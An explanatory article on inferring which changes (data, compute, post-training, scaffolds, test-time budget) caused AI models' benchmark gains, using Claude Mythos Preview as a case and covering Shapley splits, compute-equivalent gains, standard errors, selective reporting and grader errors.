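# Working out what caused an AI model's benchmark gain when its developer discloses little

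## What can change between two AI models, and what outsiders are told

Attributing a benchmark gain means working out which change in how an AI model was made or tested caused it to score higher than its predecessor. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most of these models are large language models, which write text and code by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Between two releases, a developer usually changes the training data, the amount of computation and the software around the model at once, and rarely publishes how much each change contributed. Outsiders have to infer the cause from the scores, the developer's few disclosures and experiments on models they can run themselves.

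### One jump and the explanations for it

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long report that accompanied the new model, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software-engineering tasks, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. The Olympiad took place after the new model's training data cutoff, so memorised solutions cannot explain that result.

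Other gains look small because the earlier scores left little room for improvement. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 91.3% to 94.5%, and OSWorld, which tests computer use, rose from 72.7% to 79.6%. Analysts often compare such gains in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, the 3.2-point gain on GPQA is larger (0.49) than the 6.9-point gain on OSWorld (0.38), because it removed over a third of the remaining errors, while the OSWorld gain removed about a quarter.

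Anthropic also scored its models on a single scale, the AECI. This is its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been improving along a fairly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored above it. Anthropic estimated the recent rate of improvement at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the earlier period ends. The error bars are wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely.

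Anthropic attributes the gain to human research. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that AI assistance had played no significant part in the advances it could identify. It declined to describe those advances publicly because the details are "research-sensitive", though it gave external reviewers more information. An outsider who accepts this account can rule out AI speeding up its own development as the cause, but still does not know whether the research concerned data, model design or some later stage of training.

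Others have guessed at the cause. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose writer says they have no inside information, attributes the broad, modest gains to a much larger model and the dramatic gains in cybersecurity to practice on hacking tasks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had enlarged or improved the first stage of training, and guessed that this stage used roughly 10^27 arithmetic operations. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that 10^27 is about what the industry's long-run trend would predict, though Anthropic could still have been above its own trend. The writer Ramez Naam doubts that there is much to explain. In Naam's analysis, which *Claude Mythos #3* reports, Anthropic's models went from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, so Anthropic caught up without the whole field speeding up.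 Greenblatt disputes this analysis.

Most of these explanations are compatible. A bigger model, new practice tasks and a late start could each have supplied some of the jump. The next release did not settle the question. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about 1 point above the old AECI line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. The difference fits a one-off increase in size, since Opus is reportedly the smaller tier, but it also fits a new training method that had not yet reached the Opus models.

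### How developers make a model, and where the score can move

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. The developer first assembles a corpus of web pages, code, licensed datasets and a growing share of synthetic text written by other models, then uses software to remove duplicates and junk. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across this corpus, and the result is the base model. Cleaner and more relevant text raises scores because less of the training is wasted. Better data may matter more than anything else on the list. In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI points out that the algorithms of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models almost six years apart, differ too little to explain the measured improvement in efficiency. The post suggests that better data explains most of the improvement,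 though its writer is not sure that the numbers support this.

A corpus can also raise a score for a bad reason. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. When Anthropic searched its own corpus for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts, it found most of the question-and-answer pairs there. (The model did no worse on 100 rewritten questions, so memory probably contributed little in that case.)

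The architecture is the layout of the calculations that turn input into a prediction. A better architecture gets more from the same training. Researchers express this as a compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for a given score. This factor may differ between small and large models. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

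Training compute itself is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pretraining there is a standard approximation:

**compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Many newer models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula uses only the active parameters. The formula leaves out later training stages and all the trial runs.

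More compute allows a larger model, more training text, or both. The effect appears first in the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly the base model predicts text held back from training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token, averaged over the test text. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss does not reflect later training, which makes it useful for separating the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. OpenAI and Anthropic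 both published their loss curves at the end of 2026.

Towards the end of pretraining, developers often train the model on more mathematics, code or very long documents. This late-stage data is a small part of the total but can change a particular benchmark score substantially. The GraphWalks benchmark fills the model's input with a network of random codes, and the model must find those a given number of steps from a starting point. On its harder version, Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.0%. Some people on Twitter took this as a sign of a new "looped" architecture. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* considers it more likely that Anthropic added similar synthetic exercises, probably early in post-training, but the published scores are consistent with either explanation.

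Post-training is all the training done after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, from which the model learns to follow instructions and set out its reasoning. Raschka summarizes post-training as the stage that lets a model use the knowledge it gained in pretraining. A base model can fail a test on material it learned in pretraining only because its answers are not in the form the grader requires.

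The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. RL works best where a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests. According to *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, hacking suits RL well because it is far easier to check that an attack succeeded than to devise one, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. RL on hacking tasks would produce such a lead, but a general improvement in programming might too.

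Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and it can happen at several points. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Anyone who applies the formula above to a distilled model will therefore find it surprisingly good for its compute, and may wrongly credit a clever method.

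The last two ingredients do not change the model's parameters. A scaffold (also called a harness) is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. On FigQA, which asks about figures from biology papers, Opus 4.6 scored 58.5% without tools and 75.1% with a set of Python tools. Mythos Preview scored 79.7% without tools. Adding tools to the older model therefore raised the score by 16.6 points, which is most of the 21.2-point gain from replacing it.

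Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for example on long reasoning or repeated attempts. More of it usually raises the score, and a reduction can hide progress. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (86.9% against 83.7%), but it used 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for the older model.

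When several of these changes happen together, each can be a confound for the others, meaning that it could also explain the result. The standard remedy is an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Developers can run ablations on their own models, but outsiders seldom can because they lack the data and the parameters. Even with full access, it may not be possible to divide the gain cleanly among the changes. RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, so part of the gain needs both the RL and the extra test-time compute.

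### What developers publish, and why so little

Anyone could do the GPT-3 calculation because OpenAI's 2020 paper gave the parameter count, the number of tokens and a list of the data sources. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave none of these, and also omitted the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them all.

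Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, runs to more than 200 pages, of which about one describes training. That page lists the kinds of data used (public web text, public and private datasets, synthetic data), mentions deduplication and filtering, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The account of training contains no parameter count, token count, compute figure or division between pretraining and RL. It is also nearly identical to April's description of Mythos Preview. The sentence on data sources is the same, and "substantial post-training" has become "rigorous post-training". Comparing the two descriptions therefore doesn't show what Anthropic changed in those five months.

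The card states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters but different safeguards, so any difference between those two comes from the safeguards. Developers document testing much better than training. The April card, for example, gives the reasoning effort and number of trials behind each score, and often the token limit.

Competition remains the main reason developers disclose little. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concedes that even publishing OpenAI's loss curve "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers this acceptable for the sake of shared safety measures. The cause of a gain is more useful to a rival than a loss curve, because the rival can copy it. Safety is another reason for secrecy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* argues that the model's parameters are less dangerous to reveal than the fact that RL on cyberattacks works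 so well, and adds that anybody could guess this from the announcement. If that guess is correct, keeping the fact secret delays others only briefly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accepts that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies and proposes publishing regular figures, including how a company divides its computing power.

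### Who needs correct attributions

Forecasters need these details because the cause of a gain affects how fast progress is likely to continue. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculates that if the pace of the Mythos jump continued, by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take a human expert about five years. The post considers this unlikely and leans towards Mythos Preview being an outlier. If Anthropic simply trained a larger model than usual, progress should fall back towards the earlier trend once compute does. Forecasters often have to guess at the inputs as well. To predict GPT-5, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* first estimated that GPT-4.5 was about five times the size of GPT-4o, then considered whether OpenAI would build on GPT-4.5 itself or distil it into a smaller model.

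Regulators have a more direct stake, since several laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. These thresholds work only while capability comes mainly from compute. In its newsletter post, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. At the central figure, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach this year would take 10^25 next year, and a model trained with that amount would fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26.

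Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including RL. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that this looked like very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the Mythos models to have used more. It is therefore unclear whether compute limits would have caught the model that alarmed people in April.

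Researchers also choose their subjects partly on a view of what drives progress. If RL on well-built practice tasks produced the cyber gains, work on how RL changes a model's behaviour is urgent. In that case, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicts that existing open models will reach similar hacking ability within about a year. If the gains came mostly from the size of the base model, far fewer groups can reproduce them, and people defending software have longer to prepare.

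## Stating a causal claim that can be tested

The claim "Reinforcement learning caused the gain" compares the released model with the same model made without the new RL. The developer almost never releases the second model and may never have trained it.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the definition behind this. Every unit under study (a patient, a field of wheat, here a model) has two potential results: Y_t if it receives the treatment, and Y_c if it receives some stated alternative. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

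**effect = Y_t − Y_c**

Only one of the two results happens, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and gives the example of a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Nobody can learn how that pupil would have scored after a year on the standard one.

There are two ways around the problem, and both need assumptions that nobody can fully check. One is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials, as people do when they flick a switch on and off to see whether it controls a lamp. This is reasonable for scaffolds and test-time compute, because a model's parameters do not change between two tests. The other is to compare the average result across many units with the treatment to the average across many without it. That gives an average effect across models, which may be far from the effect in the model in question.

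Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to an alternative, and the choice of alternative matters a great deal for AI models. "Without the new RL" could mean no RL at all, last year's RL, or the same compute spent on more pretraining. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage as the final model's performance minus that of a model trained with the stage skipped. By this definition, pretraining accounts for almost the whole score, since the later stages have nothing to build on without it. That is true but does not explain why a new model beats an old one. Explaining pretraining's part in that gain requires using the old pretraining recipe as the alternative.

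Zhang and colleagues can estimate the effect of a stage without retraining, but only with records that the developer saves during training, such as gradients. When they retrained small image and text models to check the estimates, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps that follow the stage, so the earliest stage, which in a language model is pretraining, is the hardest to judge.

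### Why two released models cannot settle it

Suppose a developer makes five changes: new data, more training compute, new post-training, a new scaffold and a larger token budget at test time. Each change can be on or off, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible versions. The developer publishes scores for only two, the one with everything off and the one with everything on. Fully describing how the score depends on the changes takes 31 numbers besides the baseline: five for the effects of single changes and 26 for the interactions among two or more. Many different combinations of values for those 31 numbers would produce the same difference between the two published scores.

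Outsiders with access to both models can do a little better than this by varying the scaffold and the token budget themselves. That gives four settings for each model, or eight of the 32 versions. The other 24 mix old and new training, and only the developer can make them. Six versions would be enough if the five changes did not affect one another, but they may, as a small example shows.

### Two changes and four scores

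Take an imaginary developer that improves its data and does more RL. For once, all four versions exist, and their scores in per cent are:

| | Old RL | More RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 40 | 55 |
| **Better data** | 50 | 75 |

The total gain is 35 points. How much of it came from the data depends on how one asks:

| Method | Data | RL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data first, then RL | 10 | 25 | 35 |
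| Add RL first, then data | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Add each alone to the old model | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Remove each alone from the new model | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Every number in the table is a correct subtraction. The numbers differ because the two changes interact: the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Data and RL separately add 10 and 15 points, which would take the score to 65. The actual score is 75, so the interaction adds the other 10 points, which require both changes. A plausible mechanism is that a base model trained on better data solves more of the practice tasks, which gives RL more successful attempts to reinforce.

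This makes the claim "X caused most of the gain" ambiguous. Without the extra RL, the new model would lose 25 of the 35 points, and without the better data it would lose 20. An RL team and a data team could therefore each claim in good faith that their change caused most of the gain.

Changes can also interfere with each other or have the same effect. If two new training methods both teach a model to check its arithmetic, removing either one lowers the score only a little because the other still works. Ablations that remove one change at a time would then make both methods look nearly worthless.

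Components also interact in real models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced individual components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much extra training compute each swap required. If the components are independent, these factors should multiply. For example, a method that halves the compute and another that cuts it to a third should together cut it to a sixth. For four of the components, the separate factors multiplied to 3.55, but swapping all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33. That combined factor was 2.7 when the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. They suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so a mechanic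 who tried this swap would overrate the modern engine.

### The Shapley split

If the 35 points must be divided between data and RL, the usual way is to average what each adds over the two possible orders. Data adds 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so its share is 15. RL adds 15 points when it comes first and 25 when it comes second, so its share is 20. The shares sum to 35, and each includes half of the interaction.

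This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. For n changes, the share of change i is

**share(i) = sum over S of [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [score(S with i) − score(S)]**

Here S is any set of the other changes, including the empty set, k is the number of changes in S, and score(S) is the score of the version with only those changes switched on. With two changes, both weights are 1/2:

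- data = ½ (50 − 40) + ½ (75 − 55) = 15
- RL = ½ (55 − 40) + ½ (75 − 50) = 20

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make this split unique. The shares add up to the total, the order of removal makes no difference, and a change that never affects the score gets nothing. If two benchmark scores are added together, each change's share of the combined gain is the sum of its shares of the two separate gains. Five changes can be removed in 120 possible orders, and the calculation needs a score for each of the 32 combinations of changes. Researchers who lack those scores sometimes apply the formula to a statistical model instead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this to divide up the variation among 809 language models.

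The Shapley value is the average amount each change would have added if the changes had arrived in random order. It is a fair rule for dividing credit, but few people making a decision need that average. A developer deciding whether to drop its expensive data pipeline needs to know that the new model would lose 20 points. A rival that has the old model and can copy only the data can expect to gain about 10. Neither would see a change of 15 points, which is the data's Shapley value. A forecaster also can't use the split to predict how much another round of RL would add.

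The data's share of the credit also depends on how finely one counts the changes. Suppose the extra RL consisted of new practice tasks and more RL compute, each useless without the other. The four scores stay the same, but three changes now share the credit, so the data's share falls from 15 to 13.3. Audoly and colleagues describe a version of the method that treats a group of inputs as a unit, which restores the 15, but somebody still has to choose the groups.

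Biewen's *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* proposes reporting the interactions separately instead, which in the example gives data 10, RL 15 and interaction 10. This seems preferable for AI models because a reader can use those three numbers and the baseline to reconstruct all four scores and answer whichever question they care about, which they can't do with "15 and 20".

### Percentage points or log-odds

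Each change's share of a gain also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a model's score rises from 50% to 80% after one change and then to 95% after a second, the first change contributed 30 of the 45 percentage points, or two thirds. In log-odds, it contributed 1.39 of 2.94, or 47%, so the second change contributed more.

Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. If each change alone raises a score from 50% to 80%, each multiplies the odds of success by four. With no interaction in log-odds, together they multiply the odds by sixteen, and the score is 94%. In percentage points, the same result looks like strong interference because the combined gain is 44 points rather than 60, even though a 60-point gain would put the score above 100%.

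Mertens and colleagues divide gains in log-odds because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and working in raw scores would treat that curve as a straight line and bias the attribution. That is a good reason to use log-odds when relating scores to inputs, but percentage points are still the natural unit for someone who wants to know how many more tasks get done. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. In the data and RL example, the Shapley share of data is 43% on both scales. A claim about shares should still name its scale, because a reader can't tell in advance whether the choice matters.

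### Compute as a common unit

A third option is the compute-efficiency gain, which many papers call the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the change, and measure its score.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C and with the change.
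3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the change raised this score as much as using five times the training compute would have. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute added about 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If that rate held for the imaginary developer, better data alone would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.3, more RL alone by 5.9, and the two together by about 80. Multiplying the separate factors gives only 19, so the interaction remains in the new unit.

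Outsiders can rarely complete step 3, because they would need a series of models trained the old way at different sizes. But they can often get a lower bound on how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Davidson and colleagues did this for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those benchmarks the tools had the same effect as increasing training compute by a factor of at least 20. The comparison is rough, since the two models differed in more than their tools.

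Each figure applies to only one test. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of a factor of over 3,900 on following instructions, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. The figures also leave out the cost of running the model. Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of a factor of more than 26 on a maths benchmark, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. And if the old method stops improving below the new score, no amount of compute would bring it up to that score, so the gain is undefined.

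A bigger difficulty is that the factor may grow with scale, as it did when Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs. They therefore define the gain as a function of compute. When the factor grows with scale, architecture and compute interact, as data and RL do in the example. A developer that adopts the better architecture and also trains a larger model gets an extra gain that neither change would produce alone.

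Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360 from all the innovations they considered. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. There is much better evidence that the effect exists than there is for its size. They also found that many smaller improvements made since 2017 do not grow with scale, so only some results from small models carry over to large ones.

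If gains grow with scale, whether you measure any progress can depend on which older method you compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, with no new inventions along the way. All use the same design, called mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, where it stays at a constant factor of 2.

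### A template for the claim

A causal claim about a benchmark gain is ready for testing when it names the model, the alternative, the test and its unit, the test-time budget, the size of the effect and the result that would refute it. Take Claude Mythos Preview's jump on GraphWalks, from 38.7% to 80.0%. The guess that Anthropic "trained on that sort of thing" is too vague to be wrong. A version that could be wrong looks like this:

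| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview, as announced in April 2026 |
| Alternative | The same model, with ordinary long documents in place of synthetic graph exercises and the same training compute |
| Test and unit | The harder version of GraphWalks, in percentage points |
| Test-time budget | The same prompt, tools, token limit and number of attempts for every model |
| Size | The exercises account for at least half of the 41.3-point gain |
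| Refuted if | The alternative model scores above about 59% |

"Account for" here means the part of the gain that the finished model would lose without the exercises. A separate claim that the architecture accounts for at least half of the gain could also be true, because some of the gain may depend on both. Anyone who wants the shares to add up to the whole gain has to say so and choose a rule for dividing the part that depends on both.

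Only Anthropic could train the alternative model, so outsiders have to work out what else would be true if the claim were right, and write it down before they look. If the exercises caused most of the gain, the new model's lead should be much smaller on long-input tasks that look nothing like a network of codes. A lead of similar size on those tasks, measured in log-odds, would be strong evidence against the claim. A smaller lead would be only weak evidence for it, because those tasks might also make less use of a new architecture. The most useful task would need many chained steps but not resemble the exercises, since a "looped" architecture should help with it and practice on graphs should not.

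## Checking that both scores were measured the same way

A benchmark score can rise without the model improving, through luck, selective reporting, a change in the grading code, a better scaffold or a larger token budget. An outsider should check for these before looking for a cause in training, because some of the checks need only published results and simple arithmetic.

### How far a score moves by chance

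The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

A benchmark score's standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score of 70% on 500 questions, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. For 70% on 30 questions, it is about 8 points. The measured score falls within two standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time.

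A gain is the difference between two scores, and both have errors. If the errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, so the difference between two models near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points on 500 questions and 12 points on 30. Claude Mythos Preview's 24-point gain on SWE-bench Pro would be about eight standard errors on a benchmark of 500 tasks, which rules out luck. Its gain on GPQA Diamond, from 91.3% to 94.5%, has a standard error of about 2.6 points because that benchmark has only 198 questions. Much of that gain could be luck, even though it looks large in log-odds.

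The 2.6 points are probably too pessimistic, because both models answered the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and this cancels out in the difference. What matters is how often the models disagree. If the new model alone solves b questions and the old model alone solves c, then

**gain = (b − c) / n**

**standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n**

Suppose the old model scores 70% and the new one 73% on the same 500 questions, with 35 solved only by the new model and 20 only by the old. Comparing the models question by question gives a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 3-point gain is two standard errors. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points, which makes the same gain look like weak evidence of improvement.

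Pairing reduces the standard error less when the models succeed on different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7% on Senior SWE-Bench, a test of coding agents. Each model solved 33 tasks, which implies a total of 95. All three solved 13 tasks, and at least one solved 55. These counts imply that the results for any two of the models differed on 28 tasks on average, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 6.9 without pairing. One of the tied models could therefore be 10 points better than another on tasks of this kind.

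### Gains that disappeared on a second run

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Scores varied most on two mathematics exams with 30 and 40 questions. On the shorter exam, AIME 2024, each question is worth 3.3 points.

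Other settings mattered too. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one software package for running benchmarks and 17.7% with another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose makers had reported gains from RL. Several of these models, including the OpenRS family, had started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The makers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Under common settings and averaged over ten seeds, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, so the retest found no reliable gain.

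Another RL model, DeepScaleR, kept its lead over its starting model. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 exam, a gain of 8.3 points, and 30.3% on the 2025 exam, where the starting model scored 22.3%. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.6 points for the 2024 gain, but that covers only the variation between runs. Repeating an exam does not add questions, so the similar gain on the 2025 exam is more reassuring than ten more runs of the 2024 exam would be.

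A weak baseline can also produce an apparent gain. Models trained to follow instructions score lower without the prompt format they were trained on, and reasoning models score lower when a token limit cuts off their answers. If a developer tests the old model under such conditions and the new one properly, the difference between their scores includes the points the old model lost to poor testing.

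The choice of baseline matters even when every test is fair. An RL method called Oat-Zero raised the score of a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that base model scored 82.9%. RL clearly improved the base model, but on this test it did no better than the existing alternative. (On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero was well ahead of the Qwen version.)

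These experiments used small models and mostly short exams. On MATH500, which is longer, most standard deviations were below 2 points, so random seeds are unlikely to explain a large gain on a large benchmark.

### Choosing the best of many results

Even a careful measurement misleads if the developer makes it many times and publishes the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private variants before a release and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

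Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance. The highest rating will be about two standard errors above the true value, on average. If the developer compares this variant with an older model that it tested once, the apparent gain includes those two standard errors of luck.

There are two reasonable replies to this criticism, but both have limits. The variants may really differ, in which case picking the winner is ordinary product development, but nobody can estimate how much of its lead was luck without the discarded scores. Votes that arrive after the release also gradually reduce the effect of lucky early votes, but this helps only if the company releases the variant it tested and readers wait for enough new votes.

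On any benchmark, developers who use test scores to choose between prompts, scaffolds or saved versions of a model may pick one that scored well partly by luck. Testing the chosen version again on new questions gives a score that doesn't benefit from that selection.

### When the grader causes the difference

Grading is simple when a question has one short answer, but harder for agents, which are models that take a series of actions through a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard, usually called HAL, that runs agents through shared test software. The researchers made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published the logs.

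*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) used those logs to check the scores. In one HAL benchmark, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated airline customer. On the tasks that involve the booking database, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than one built for the benchmark. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often stopped after a closing message without triggering that ending. The grader had scored only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised scaffold, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a notice, but left the old scores in place.

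Grading code also changes between model releases. Liu applied an updated grader to saved results from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The update was correct, and its developers had announced it. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, the regrading software misread four files without giving an error message, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

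The safest way to compare the scores is to run both models again with the same version of the grader. Even this can fail if the old model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's parameters without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers may serve a compressed version.

### Swapping models and scaffolds

Developers often release a new model with a new scaffold, so the published gain combines the effects of both. Separating them takes four tests, pairing each model, old and new, with each scaffold. All four should use the same tasks, grader and budget, and each needs enough repeats to measure the variation between runs. If the developer's new scaffold is private, an outsider can still compare the models using two public scaffolds.

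Public results for CORE-Bench Hard come close to this design. The benchmark has 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. HAL first used CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, and later added Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared database of evaluation results, gives the CORE-Agent scores, and the HAL page *Claude Code* gives the others:

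| | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Opus 4.5 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| **CORE-Agent** | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| **Claude Code** | 42.2% | 77.8% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scores 8.9 points lower than Opus 4.1. With Claude Code, it scores 35.6 points higher. Someone who compared Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would see a gain of 26.7 points, although changing only the model or only the scaffold lowered the score. The interaction between model and scaffold is 44.4 points, more than the whole gain.

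Each 8.9-point drop is only four tasks and could easily be chance. The interaction is probably real, since its standard error is about 14 points. Opus 4.5 may have been trained more with tools like Claude Code, or CORE-Agent may contain workarounds for older models that hinder newer ones. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

The comparison is also flawed because nobody matched the budgets and the grading contained errors. According to the HAL page *CORE-Bench Hard*, correcting those errors by hand widened Claude Code's advantage with Opus 4.5. HAL had published the weak CORE-Agent result for Opus 4.5 a week before the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported the much better one. After three days of checks, Kapoor announced in December 2025 that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

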